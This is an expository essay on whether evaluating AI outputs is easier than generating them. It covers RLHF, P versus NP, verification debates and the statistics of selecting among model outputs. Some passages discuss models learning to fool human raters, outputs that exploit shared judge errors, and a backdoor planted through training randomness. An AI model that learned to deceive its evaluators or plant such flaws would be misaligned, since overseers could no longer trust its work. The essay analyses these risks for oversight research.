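# Is judging an answer easier than producing it? Human feedback and ideas beyond human ability

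## How human feedback trains a model, and the argument about checking and finding

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it mostly on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Raters, usually paid contractors, read several answers to the same request and choose the better ones. Training then shifts the model towards the kind of answer they preferred.

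Under this method, raters only have to recognize a good answer, not write one, so a model might learn to produce better answers than any of its raters could. People who expect this usually argue that judging work is generally easier than producing it. Many point to computer science, where most specialists believe that some problems have answers that are quick to check but extremely slow to find. If judging is also easier than producing in research, people could train AI systems to come up with scientific ideas beyond human ability, and would only have to judge the results.

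### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model generates text a fragment of a word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt therefore gives different outputs on different tries, some better than others, and RLHF relies on these differences.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out what became the standard method. They began with GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text, and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked four to nine outputs from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs, each recording which of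 two outputs a person preferred.

Ranking by hand every output that training calls for would be slow and expensive, so the researchers fitted a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. It takes a prompt and an output and returns a number. A rule for turning differences in score into probabilities gives the number its meaning. If outputs A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

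P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, two points to 88%, and three points to 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train game-playing programs and simulated robots. They likened it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Researchers fit the reward model by adjusting it until it gives high probability to the choices raters made. Formally, they minimise the average of −log P over all the recorded pairs, where P is the probability the model gives to the rater's choice. Stiennon and colleagues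 (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the same procedure to summaries of Reddit posts.

In the last stage the model answers prompts with no person looking. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the word choices in high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty, so that the training maximises

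r(y) − β · log(p_new(y) / p_start(y))

Here y is the output, p_new(y) is its probability under the model in training, and p_start(y) is its probability under the earlier model, which was trained only to imitate the contractors. β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from its starting point. Without a penalty like this, training tends to find outputs that score well but are otherwise poor.

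Raters preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

### Why comparisons might go further than imitation

A model trained by imitation can't become much better than the people who wrote its examples. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) note in *AI safety via debate* that a model which fits human answers cannot improve on them, except by smoothing out unsystematic errors. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) similarly write in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that teaching methods typically do not lead to strongly superhuman performance if they require the person to already know roughly how to do the task.

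The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggested that RLHF beats imitation partly because people find it easier to compare answers than to write them. His example, recorded in *State of GPT* (2023) on Lawrence Wu's blog, was that comparing two haikus about paperclips is much easier than writing one. The two methods also give the model different feedback. Nathan Lambert explains in his textbook, the RLHF Book, that imitation pushes the model, fragment by fragment, towards one particular text, while RLHF grades whole responses and also penalises bad ones.

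The InstructGPT results fit Karpathy's explanation, since raters preferred the full model to the version that had only imitated the contractors. They are weaker evidence for superhuman answers. The full model was compared with that version, not with the contractors' own writing, so the experiment doesn't show whether any output was better than a contractor could have written with enough time.

### Rating and verification

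Judging an answer can mean either verifying it or rating it. Verification is deciding whether an answer meets a stated standard, such as whether a number divides evenly or whether each line of a proof follows from the ones before. Rating is a fallible judgement of how good an answer is, or which of two is better.

RLHF depends on human ratings. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that a reward model predicted the choices of raters outside its training data 69.6% of the time. Two people checking long divisions would disagree much less often. Christiano and colleagues allowed for rater error in their formula by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, however large the gap in quality between the two options.

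When a program can check answers, developers can drop the reward model and train on the program's verdict. The RLHF Book treats this as a separate method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and leaves RLHF mainly for style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Research ideas mostly have to be rated rather than checked by a program. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a test of how well AI systems judge research proposals, its researchers had to use human judgement as the ground truth. Humans often disagreed, so the researchers focused on cases where people agreed.

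### The argument, premise by premise

The idea that an answer can be easier to check than to produce is about as old as modern RLHF. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot demonstrate it. A year later, Irving and colleagues drew a comparison with the complexity classes P and NP (roughly, problems whose answers are easy to compute and problems whose answers are easy to check). Leike and colleagues then made the idea an explicit assumption, that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". If so, they pointed out, users could train systems to solve tasks the users could not solve themselves.

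Jan Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, gave the best-known statement of the argument in December 2022. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) calls the idea that judging an answer is easier than producing it a "very general principle". His examples include formal problems, spectator sports, peer review, employee assessment, and smartphones, which buyers can compare far more easily than they could build. He allows for exceptions, such as cryptography, and says his examples do not prove that the principle holds for alignment research.

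Karpathy (2024), in *RLHF is just barely RL*, makes a more modest version of Leike's claim. He says an average rater who would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips can pick a good-looking one from a few candidates. He calls this difference between how well someone checks answers and how well they produce them the generator-discriminator gap, also known as the generation-verification gap. He makes this point while criticizing RLHF as a weak method, far less effective than training on a real score was for the Go program AlphaGo.

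To get from there to superhuman ideas takes more than the gap. Call an idea superhuman if none of the available raters could have produced it in the time available. The argument then needs four premises:

1. The model sometimes generates a superhuman idea.
2. A rater who sees the idea can recognise how good it is.
3. That recognition reaches the training signal, so that the reward model gives ideas of this kind higher scores.
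4. Training on those scores makes such ideas commoner, without also teaching the model to fool the rater.

Leike's principle bears mostly on premise 2, and the other three could fail even if it held. For premise 3, suppose a superhuman idea appears once in a thousand outputs. A ranking of nine outputs then has about a 0.9% chance of including one, and 33,000 rankings would contain around 300. The reward model would have to learn from those few hundred cases what distinguishes such ideas. It also learns to predict the raters as a group, so one discerning rater is not enough. If one rater in ten sees the merit of a strange idea and the other nine prefer the conventional one beside it, the formula above scores the strange idea 2.2 points lower, and training makes it rarer.

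Premise 4 depends on the judges as much as on the model. If raters can't tell a brilliant idea from a bad one that looks brilliant, both earn the same score. So it matters how often raters recognise good ideas, and also what share of bad outputs they approve (their false positive rate).

### Why the argument matters for research by AI

OpenAI built a research programme on the principle that evaluating work is easier than producing it. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike proposed automating the production of most alignment research and leaving people to evaluate it, which he thought was a much smaller job. In 2023 the company set up a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever and gave it four years to build a trustworthy automated alignment researcher of about human level, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike explained the plan in a podcast interview, AXRP's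 *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). If research is no easier to evaluate than to produce, a plan like this stalls, because people would have to redo the work to trust it. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* treats evaluation as the first place such plans might fail, even with AI systems that are not working against anybody.

By 2026 automated researchers existed, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes using language models to study how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. In a related project, Anthropic had its automated researchers fix faults in a model's behaviour one at a time, and chose faults whose fixes could be tested on an objective benchmark. It did so partly for safety, because flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's errors through on tasks that are hard to supervise. Leike himself,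 commenting on the first project, wrote that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. This is less confident than the view in 2022, and for now the people closest to the work seem to prefer verification to rating where it is available.

### What "easier" means

Some of the disagreement comes from the different meanings of "easier". Leike and colleagues say it could mean that a task requires less labour, less effort or fewer insights, or that it is less difficult in the complexity-theory sense. For superhuman ideas, the important distinction is whether judging an answer takes less time than producing it or requires less ability.

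Judging something can take less time than producing it without requiring less ability, and the reverse is also possible. A peer reviewer spends hours on a paper that took months, but is usually someone who could have done similar work, so it is much less clear that reviewing needs less ability. Football spectators know who is winning even though no amount of practice would let them play at that level, but watching the match takes as long as playing it. A novel is somewhere in between, since most readers can say whether it is good but have to read the whole thing first.

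An idea can be superhuman because people lack the time to find it or because they lack the ability. A chemist might have found a certain compound after ten years of looking, but she can test it in a week if someone shows it to her. For ideas like this, it is enough that checking is quick, and it seems fairly safe to say that it often is. To judge an idea she would never have had, she needs to be able to follow and weigh reasoning she could not have come up with, and reading it quickly doesn't help. Leike (2023) has both kinds of idea in mind in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* when he suggests that some alignment problems may lack solutions simple enough for people to think of, or to think of in the time they have. Evidence that judging is fast does little to support the claim that people can judge ideas they could never have had, which is the more ambitious claim and the one in dispute.

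### Three grades of superhuman idea

How far premise 2 can hold depends on what the rater can check, and with what assistance. Superhuman ideas fall into three grades.

**Grade one is work the rater can check unaided.** Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using about an hour of human feedback. A person would find it hard to demonstrate the flip by working the robot's joints, and the researchers saw no obvious way to write a formula that would reward it. Raters watched pairs of clips a second or two long and picked the better one, typically within five seconds.

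**In grade two, the rater can check an answer only with help.** Help can come from another expert, an instrument, a program or a second AI system. Irving and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaZero, a superhuman Go program. Nobody much weaker than AlphaZero can tell whether the move is good. But if a second copy plays the best reply and the two copies continue to the end of the game, a novice can count the score. Leike gives a less tidy example, a large body of code with subtle bugs that a person would miss. A second model points to a line and an input that makes it fail, and the person confirms that bug, but the code may still contain others.

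**Grade three: the rater cannot check it with any help available.** In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike imagines a system that predicts biological processes extremely well but cannot explain its predictions, and that designs a drug. People can't tell whether the drug is safe without trials, and the trials would miss side effects that appear very slowly. Raters may still approve an idea like this, but their approval is almost no evidence of whether the idea is good, so premise 2 fails.

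In all three grades, checking has to include rejecting bad ideas that resemble the good one. An idea's grade depends on who the raters are and what tools they have, so a new instrument or a better assistant can move an idea from grade three to grade two. Waiting can do the same. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) classes economic policy among the tasks "beyond human scale", which one person can neither do nor judge. Several years of growth figures might show whether a policy worked, but a model that had to wait that long for each piece of feedback would learn very slowly.

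## What complexity theory says about finding and checking

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much more time or memory it takes to solve a problem as the problem gets larger. Leike and others appeal to it because it includes an exact version of the claim that checking is easier than finding. That version is much narrower than the everyday principle, and nobody has proved it.

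### P, NP and certificates

Complexity theorists mostly study yes-or-no questions, such as whether some route through a given set of towns is shorter than 500 kilometres. They call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³ for an input of n symbols. P is the class of questions that some algorithm answers correctly in polynomial time for every input.

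NP is the class of questions for which a yes answer is fast to check. Someone who claims to have found a short route through the towns can hand it over, and adding up its length takes almost no time. The route is a certificate, meaning extra information that makes a correct answer quick to check. Formally, a question belongs to NP if there is a polynomial-time checker that accepts some polynomial-length certificate for every input whose answer is yes and accepts no certificate for any input whose answer is no. The definition puts no limit on how much more powerful than the checker whoever finds the certificate can be, which makes NP a tempting model for people who hope to supervise superhuman AI.

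The standard example is a problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables with "or", and any variable may have a "not" in front of it. The question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true at once. Here is a small case with three variables and five clauses:

1. a or b or c
2. a or b or not-c
3. a or not-b or c
4. not-a or b or not-c
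5. not-a or not-b or c

Three variables allow eight assignments:

| a | b | c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | breaks clause 1 |
| false | false | true | breaks clause 2 |
| false | true | false | breaks clause 3 |
| false | true | true | works |
| true | false | false | works |
| true | false | true | breaks clause 4 |
| true | true | false | breaks clause 5 |
| true | true | true | works |

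Someone with no better method finds a solution by working down the table. Checking a proposed solution, such as a true, b false and c false, is quicker. Clauses 1, 2 and 3 contain a, clause 4 contains not-c, and clause 5 contains not-b, so all five are true and the answer to the question is yes.

With three variables the difference hardly matters, but each extra variable doubles the table. A formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 assignments, and a computer trying a trillion a second would need about 40 billion years. Checking one assignment against 400 clauses still takes at most 1,200 look-ups. There are much faster methods than going through the table. Before October 2026, the best took about 1.307^n steps for n variables. That is around 400 billion steps for 100 variables, which is manageable, but about 10^116 steps for 1,000 variables.

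Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed independently in the early 1970s that 3-SAT, or a close relative of it, is NP-complete. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a fast algorithm can translate each problem in NP into it. A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would therefore give one for every problem in NP, including the one about the towns.

Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer itself. Most specialists believe that the converse is false, so that P ≠ NP. If they are right, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula in polynomial time, although checking a solution is always fast. As of December 2026, nobody has proved that P ≠ NP. One journal article claimed to show that satisfiability problems need something close to exhaustive search. Allender and Williams (2026), in *Comment on “SAT requires exhaustive search”*, concluded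 that the article made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

### If P equalled NP

Complexity theorists have encouraged people to see P versus NP as a question about creativity. Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog in 2006 that if P equalled NP, there would be no special value in creative leaps, and everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart. Avi Wigderson's essay *Knowledge, Creativity and P versus NP* (2009) treats P versus NP as a question about whether creativity can be automated. Much creative work is a search for something that can be checked. A mathematician looks for a proof that colleagues can follow, and an engineer looks for a design that meets a specification.

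The symphony is a weaker example than the proof. Even if P equalled NP, somebody would have to write a listener's taste down as a program before the listener could compose like Mozart. A fast search would then find something the program accepted, which might not be a symphony anyone wanted to hear.

Levin gave an exact form to the idea of generating everything and keeping what passes. His universal search, published in 1973, runs all possible programs side by side and gives a program that is L bits long a share of about 2^(−L) of the running time. Whenever a program outputs a candidate answer, the search runs the checker on it, and it stops at the first candidate that passes. Suppose some program of L bits finds a correct answer in t steps. The search then succeeds within roughly

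2^L · (t + time for one check)

steps. The factor 2^L does not depend on the size of the problem, so in the theorist's sense universal search is about as fast as the fastest method there is, including methods that nobody has discovered. In practice it's useless. A program of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, already gives a factor of around 10^301.

Drawing many outputs from a language model and keeping the best resembles Levin's search with much better guesses, because training concentrates the draws on text that makes sense. Levin's search depends completely on its checker because it stops at the first candidate that passes, so a flawed checker can make it return a wrong answer. If a 100-variable formula has a single solution and the checker wrongly accepts one bad assignment in a million, more than 10^24 wrong assignments would pass along with the right one.

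### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

P ≠ NP would leave open how large the gap between finding and checking is. To estimate it, theorists use a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. Better algorithms could reduce the exponent, but it would still grow in proportion to n. Under a strong version of the hypothesis, no algorithm beats brute force by much once the clauses are long enough. A January 2026 survey, *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"*, described the strong version as well accepted.

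Both are false. OpenAI announced a refutation by one of its models on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic released another soon afterwards. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. The o(n) in the title stands for any quantity that grows more slowly than n. Both algorithms solve 3-SAT, and even count the solutions, in about

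2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

steps, where the O hides a constant factor. Leave that constant out and take logarithms to base 2. The multiplier on n is then 1 at 65,536 variables, 0.75 at 2^64 variables and 0.5 at 2^256, a number with 78 digits. It falls extremely slowly, but it eventually drops below any fixed c, and that is enough to refute the hypothesis.

Checking went quickly. Both companies had their proofs formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Lance Fortnow explained the result two days after the announcement in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, and noted that OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler proofs, and John D. Cook reported another on 28 November in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). Impagliazzo, Paturi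 and Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis in public, agreed to help organise an independent review. Impagliazzo told AFP, in an interview published by The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret*, that researchers used to do both the glamorous work of solving and the less glamorous work of verifying and explaining. He now expected AI to do most of the solving and leave people the rest, "until next year, when AI progresses further".

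The known gap between finding and checking has narrowed, but not by enough to matter in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates how large a formula must be before the new algorithm beats the best older ones. For general 3-SAT, the estimate is about 2^(8.6 billion) variables even after improvements to the algorithm, so nobody could write down such a formula.

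In theory, too, most of the gap between finding and checking remains. For a million variables, a polynomial algorithm taking n³ steps would need about 2^60 steps, but the exponent in the new bound is still nearly proportional to n. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a 1990 conjecture that the new algorithms do not refute. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε above zero. An algorithm taking 2^(n^0.9) steps would refute this, but the October algorithms are much slower than that. Many results that relied on the old hypothesis still hold under this one, with slightly smaller exponents. Fortnow adds that the new method does not improve on known algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, because translating the problem into 3-SAT adds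 too many variables.

The refutation weakens a different part of Leike's case more. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he cited experience as well as the belief that P ≠ NP. He wrote that for most NP-complete problems, checking had turned out easier than finding for all the algorithms people could think of. A model has now found an algorithm that people hadn't, so people's failure to find a fast method is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2022 that none exists.

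Other work in 2026 supports the usual view. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a version of the P ≠ NP conjecture about arithmetic instead of logic. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that theorists have regarded it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. The permanent of a matrix is defined like the determinant but with every sign positive. The proofs show that no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute it with a number of operations that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix. P versus NP remains open.

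### Is the argument circular?

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) argues that people's intuition that checking is easier than finding comes from the wrong set of problems. Those who have thought hard about P versus NP have spent their time on problems in NP, which by definition have answers that are easy to check. P ≠ NP would imply only that some of these problems are hard to solve. It would not show how many problems, or which ones, have easily checked answers.

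Wentworth's counterexample is a task where producing an answer is easier than checking one. The task is to write a computer program that eventually finishes instead of running for ever. This is easy, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it finishes.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who introduced RLHF for deep learning, replied that the example depends on borderline cases. He compared it to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can make a twelve-inch pile, so if somebody delivers a pile of 6.0000001 inches, the customer can ask for a taller one instead of finding a better ruler. Similarly, someone might submit a program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds one. Nobody can be sure that it runs for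 ever without being sure that arithmetic is consistent, so the customer can reject it and ask for another program.

Another commenter thought Wentworth had misread what verification means in complexity theory, where a checker examines a proof that the answer is right. The producer in the example supplied a program but no proof that it halts. A customer can demand a proof and reject any that is too hard to follow.

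These replies work if the customer can reject good work without losing much. When simple halting programs are plentiful, rejecting every halting program without a simple proof loses nothing. With superhuman ideas the loss could be large, because the ones a rater can't follow may be the ones worth having. Sending back whatever is hard to judge keeps bad ideas out, but it also limits the model to ideas that come with an argument the rater understands.

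Wentworth replied to Christiano that a checker has to cope with every input, and an adversary will look for inputs that fool it, including ones that don't look borderline to the person checking. He thought everyday experience is misleading because people mostly delegate work that is easy to check. Reviewers find it easier to review papers than to write them because nobody expects them to catch every mistake. Christiano accepted part of this. He said tractable fraud isn't certain to be caught, but he thought a meaningful chance of catching it was enough for delegating work to AI. That seems right for a contractor who loses a client when caught. It's less clear for a model in training, which may produce thousands of attempts and keep whichever habits passed the check.

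### Things that are easier to make than to check

One reply to Wentworth offered semiprimes, which are products of two primes, as a better example than halting. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 takes a moment. A person given only 8,633 and asked whether it is a semiprime would need 23 divisions before reaching 89 if they tried each prime in turn. With numbers hundreds of digits long, multiplication is still instant, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product on an ordinary computer.

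Leike's own exceptions include hashes, signatures and encrypted pictures. A hash function turns any file into a short string that nobody knows how to turn back. Hashing a photograph of a dog is easy, but someone who sees only the string cannot tell that the photograph showed a dog. Writing one's own signature is likewise easier than judging whether a signature is genuine.

A certificate makes some of these cases easy to check. Whoever multiplied 89 by 97 can hand over both factors, and whoever hashed the photograph can supply it for anybody to hash again. Checking these is hard only when the maker withholds that information. The signature is different because whether it is genuine depends on who wrote it, which can't be determined from its shape alone. Some research has the same problem. A table of measurements that a model invented can be identical to one that came from an instrument, so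 a reader with only the table cannot tell them apart.

The cryptographic examples also rest on unproved assumptions. If P equalled NP in a practical sense, a computer could factor the number and find a file to match the hash. AI has begun to weaken such assumptions. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic on a new quantum algorithm that attacks some of the mathematical problems behind two encryption standards. The algorithm is faster than earlier methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses.

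Claims that something does not exist cause more trouble than any of these. If we add three clauses to the small formula above, one to rule out each row of the table that worked, no assignment satisfies it. One row is enough to show that a formula has a solution, but the obvious way to show that this one has none is to check that all eight rows fail. Deciding whether a formula has no solution is a problem in co-NP, the class of problems where a "no" answer has a short certificate. Most theorists think that NP and co-NP differ, which is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. If they are right, some formulas without a solution also have no short proof that none exists.

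"This code has no security hole" and "this plan has no hidden purpose" have the same form. One counterexample disproves either claim, but an argument for either has to cover every possible input. Leike gives a worrying case in which someone can plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used to train it, and an evaluator who doesn't know the trick will miss the flaw in the training code. He also suggests that when code might be malicious, and therefore unsafe to test by running, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding what is wrong with it.

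Christiano replied that a correct claim about a flaw is usually easy to confirm. Finding a security hole in a large program is hard, but once someone points it out, others can see it, and if they still disagree, the finder can demonstrate an attack. He had looked at entries to a contest for malicious code that looks innocent and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they were explained. He asked for examples where even the explanation was hard to follow. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice such examples if they existed, so not having seen any proves little. Another commenter pointed out that fixing reported flaws one by one never lets anyone trust a claim that none are left.

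A helper that reports flaws is useful because it turns a hopeless search into many small checks. The main limit on Christiano's argument seems to be that people can rely on a report of no flaws only as far as they trust the helper to have looked properly and reported what it found. Debate between two AI systems, each with a reason to expose the other's mistakes, is meant to provide that trust. In theory, it lets a weak judge settle far more questions than certificates alone would.

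### What human rating lacks

Certificates work for 3-SAT partly because the problem has an exact standard. Under a given assignment, each clause is either true or false, so two honest checkers can't disagree. Ordinary rating of answers lacks such a standard. There is no exact definition of a promising research idea, for example, so each rater applies a private standard, and the model is trained to meet an average of those standards, which may match nobody's idea of promising.

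Raters also usually have no short certificate to check. In a 3-SAT problem, the assignment is both the answer and the proof that it is right. Mathematics often provides certificates too, because a proof is a certificate for its theorem, so AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 was also the means of checking the result. A proposed drug has no such certificate, since its chemical formula doesn't prove that it is safe. An idea about how to organise a laboratory, or which question to work on next, may never get one.

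The check in 3-SAT is also free of errors, but complexity theorists do allow checkers that sometimes err. If a checker errs at random a third of the time, running it 100 times and taking the majority verdict brings the error rate well below 1%, as long as the mistakes in each run are independent of the others. Asking more human raters therefore helps when they misread lines because they are tired, since those mistakes are roughly independent, but not when they all make the same mistake because they prefer confident prose.

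Complexity theory also differs from RLHF in that it compares finding and checking for the same kind of computer. The checker can always solve the problem itself, so checking is never much harder than solving. In RLHF the model generates answers and a person rates them, so the rater has no such fallback when the model produces an idea she could not have had.

### Worst cases and particular cases

Even where all the conditions hold, P ≠ NP concerns only the hardest inputs as they grow without limit. If it is true, every polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT fails on some formulas. It has no consequences for any particular formula, since a program could store the answers for any fixed list of formulas. It also allows most formulas to be easy. Existing programs often solve large practical 3-SAT problems quickly but get stuck on others. In a 1995 essay, Impagliazzo described a possible world, Heuristica,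 where NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average.

Raters judge particular answers of fixed length, and they care about the time and skill each one takes. A polynomial-time check can still take too long for a person. A checker that needs n³ steps for a proof of n lines counts as fast in complexity theory, but a person taking one second per step would need more than 30 years to check a proof of 1,000 lines. Finding an answer can also be slow in theory but quick in practice, as it is for many 3-SAT formulas that arise in engineering.

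So neither answer to the P versus NP question would settle whether Leike's principle holds for research. A proof that P ≠ NP would not help a reviewer judge a strange proposal. If someone proved that P = NP with an algorithm that takes n^1000 steps, good proposals would be no easier to find and no harder to judge.

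## What selection can draw out of a model's outputs

A rater can pick out a superhuman idea only if the model has written one. How often the model has to write one depends on how many outputs people can judge and how reliably they recognise the good one. The effects of both can be calculated with fairly simple probability, and the rater's mistakes usually matter more than the number of outputs.

### The chance that the idea turns up

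Suppose a model produces a certain idea with probability p each time it answers a prompt. One output misses the idea with probability 1 − p, and n independent outputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one contains it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 in 10,000 and the model writes 10,000 outputs, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 outputs. A rater who spent five minutes on each of 10,000 outputs would need about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work, for a single prompt.

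A language model gives some probability to every possible next fragment, so p is almost never exactly zero. But p can be so small, say 10^−30, that no computer will ever draw the idea. Also, nobody can look up p for an idea that nobody has had.

A model's average success rate over many questions is a poor guide to p for any one of them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on 128 competition mathematics problems. The model solved the average problem on 27% of tries. If the problems were equally hard, ten tries would include a correct answer 96% of the time, but they did so only 61% of the time because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Extra tries help most where the model was already fairly likely to succeed, and superhuman ideas are presumably more like those 44 problems.

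### Rare good ideas among many bad ones

Let t be the rater's true positive rate, the share of good ideas she approves, and f her false positive rate. Among the outputs she approves, the share that are good is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

With p = 1/10,000 again, t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, 10,000 outputs contain one good idea on average. The rater will probably approve it, but she will also approve about 500 bad ones. Only about 0.2% of the approved outputs are good, although she judges 95% of outputs correctly. For about half of them to be good, her false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000. In general, reaching that share requires a false positive rate about as low as the fraction of outputs that are good.

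Requiring several raters to approve an output helps much less when they make the same mistakes. If three raters judge independently and all must approve, a bad idea gets through with probability 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, and 41% of the approved outputs are good. But suppose 1% of bad ideas have some feature that fools everybody, such as a persuasive argument with a hidden flaw. Each rater still approves 5% of bad ideas, but about 1% now get approval from all three, and less than 1% of the approved outputs are good.

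| Who must approve | Good ideas approved | Bad ideas approved | Share of approved outputs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, f = 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.2% |
| One rater, f = 0.0001 | 95% | 0.01% | 49% |
| Three independent raters, each with f = 0.05 | 86% | 0.0125% | 41% |
| Three raters, each with f = 0.05, all fooled by the same 1% of bad ideas | 86% | 1% | 0.8% |

A hundred raters would do no better against that 1%. Shared errors like this are common among AI judges. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, each judged by eight language models. A third of these answers had been accepted by at least six of the eight. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority vote of nine slightly raised the acceptance of wrong answers, from 51% to 53%. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the same vote cut the share of wrong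 answers accepted by a quarter.

If someone submits one approved output at random, the chance that it is good can't exceed the share in the last column, however many outputs the model writes. The rater with f = 0.05 gets within 1% of her ceiling after about 90 outputs.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured such ceilings in programming. They had models repeatedly write solutions to short coding tasks and accepted any that passed the tasks' original tests, which covered only a few inputs. They then checked the accepted solutions against a much larger hidden set of tests. The weaker models' accepted solutions failed these tests more often, and some of these models failed so often that even with unlimited tries they could not have matched a single attempt by the stronger GPT-4o.

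Stroebl and colleagues also considered the harm done by wrong solutions that pass the check. When that harm was four times the benefit of a correct solution, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they compared. The models tended to solve easy tasks within a few tries, so the later tries went mostly to hard tasks, where a solution that passed was more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as an exception, because a proof checker doesn't accept wrong proofs.

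The false positive rate also depends on which model wrote the programs. Iyengar compared 17 models on one of the same benchmarks and found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. GPT-4o writes fewer wrong programs, so its accepted programs are still better overall. But its mistakes are harder to catch, so a rater good enough for today's model may not be good enough for its successor.

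### When quality comes in degrees

Ideas are rarely just good or bad, and RLHF raters mostly compare outputs instead of approving them. A common procedure is best-of-n, which means drawing n outputs and keeping the one rated highest. Suppose that quality and rating both follow a bell curve and are jointly normal with correlation r, where r = 1 means that ratings track quality perfectly and r = 0 means that they are noise. On average, the output kept is better than the model's average by

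r · m(n) standard deviations

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. The top rating is on average m(n) standard deviations above the mean, and only a fraction r of that lead reflects quality.

| Outputs drawn | m(n), the gain with perfect ratings | Gain with r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
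| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 |

The gain grows slowly with n because m(n) is never more than √(2 ln n). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this standard bound to show a limit on what any selection method can achieve. Doubling the gain from 100 outputs requires around two million. Improving the rater helps much more than adding outputs. With r = 0.8, the best of 100 outputs is about as good as the best of 10,000 with r = 0.5.

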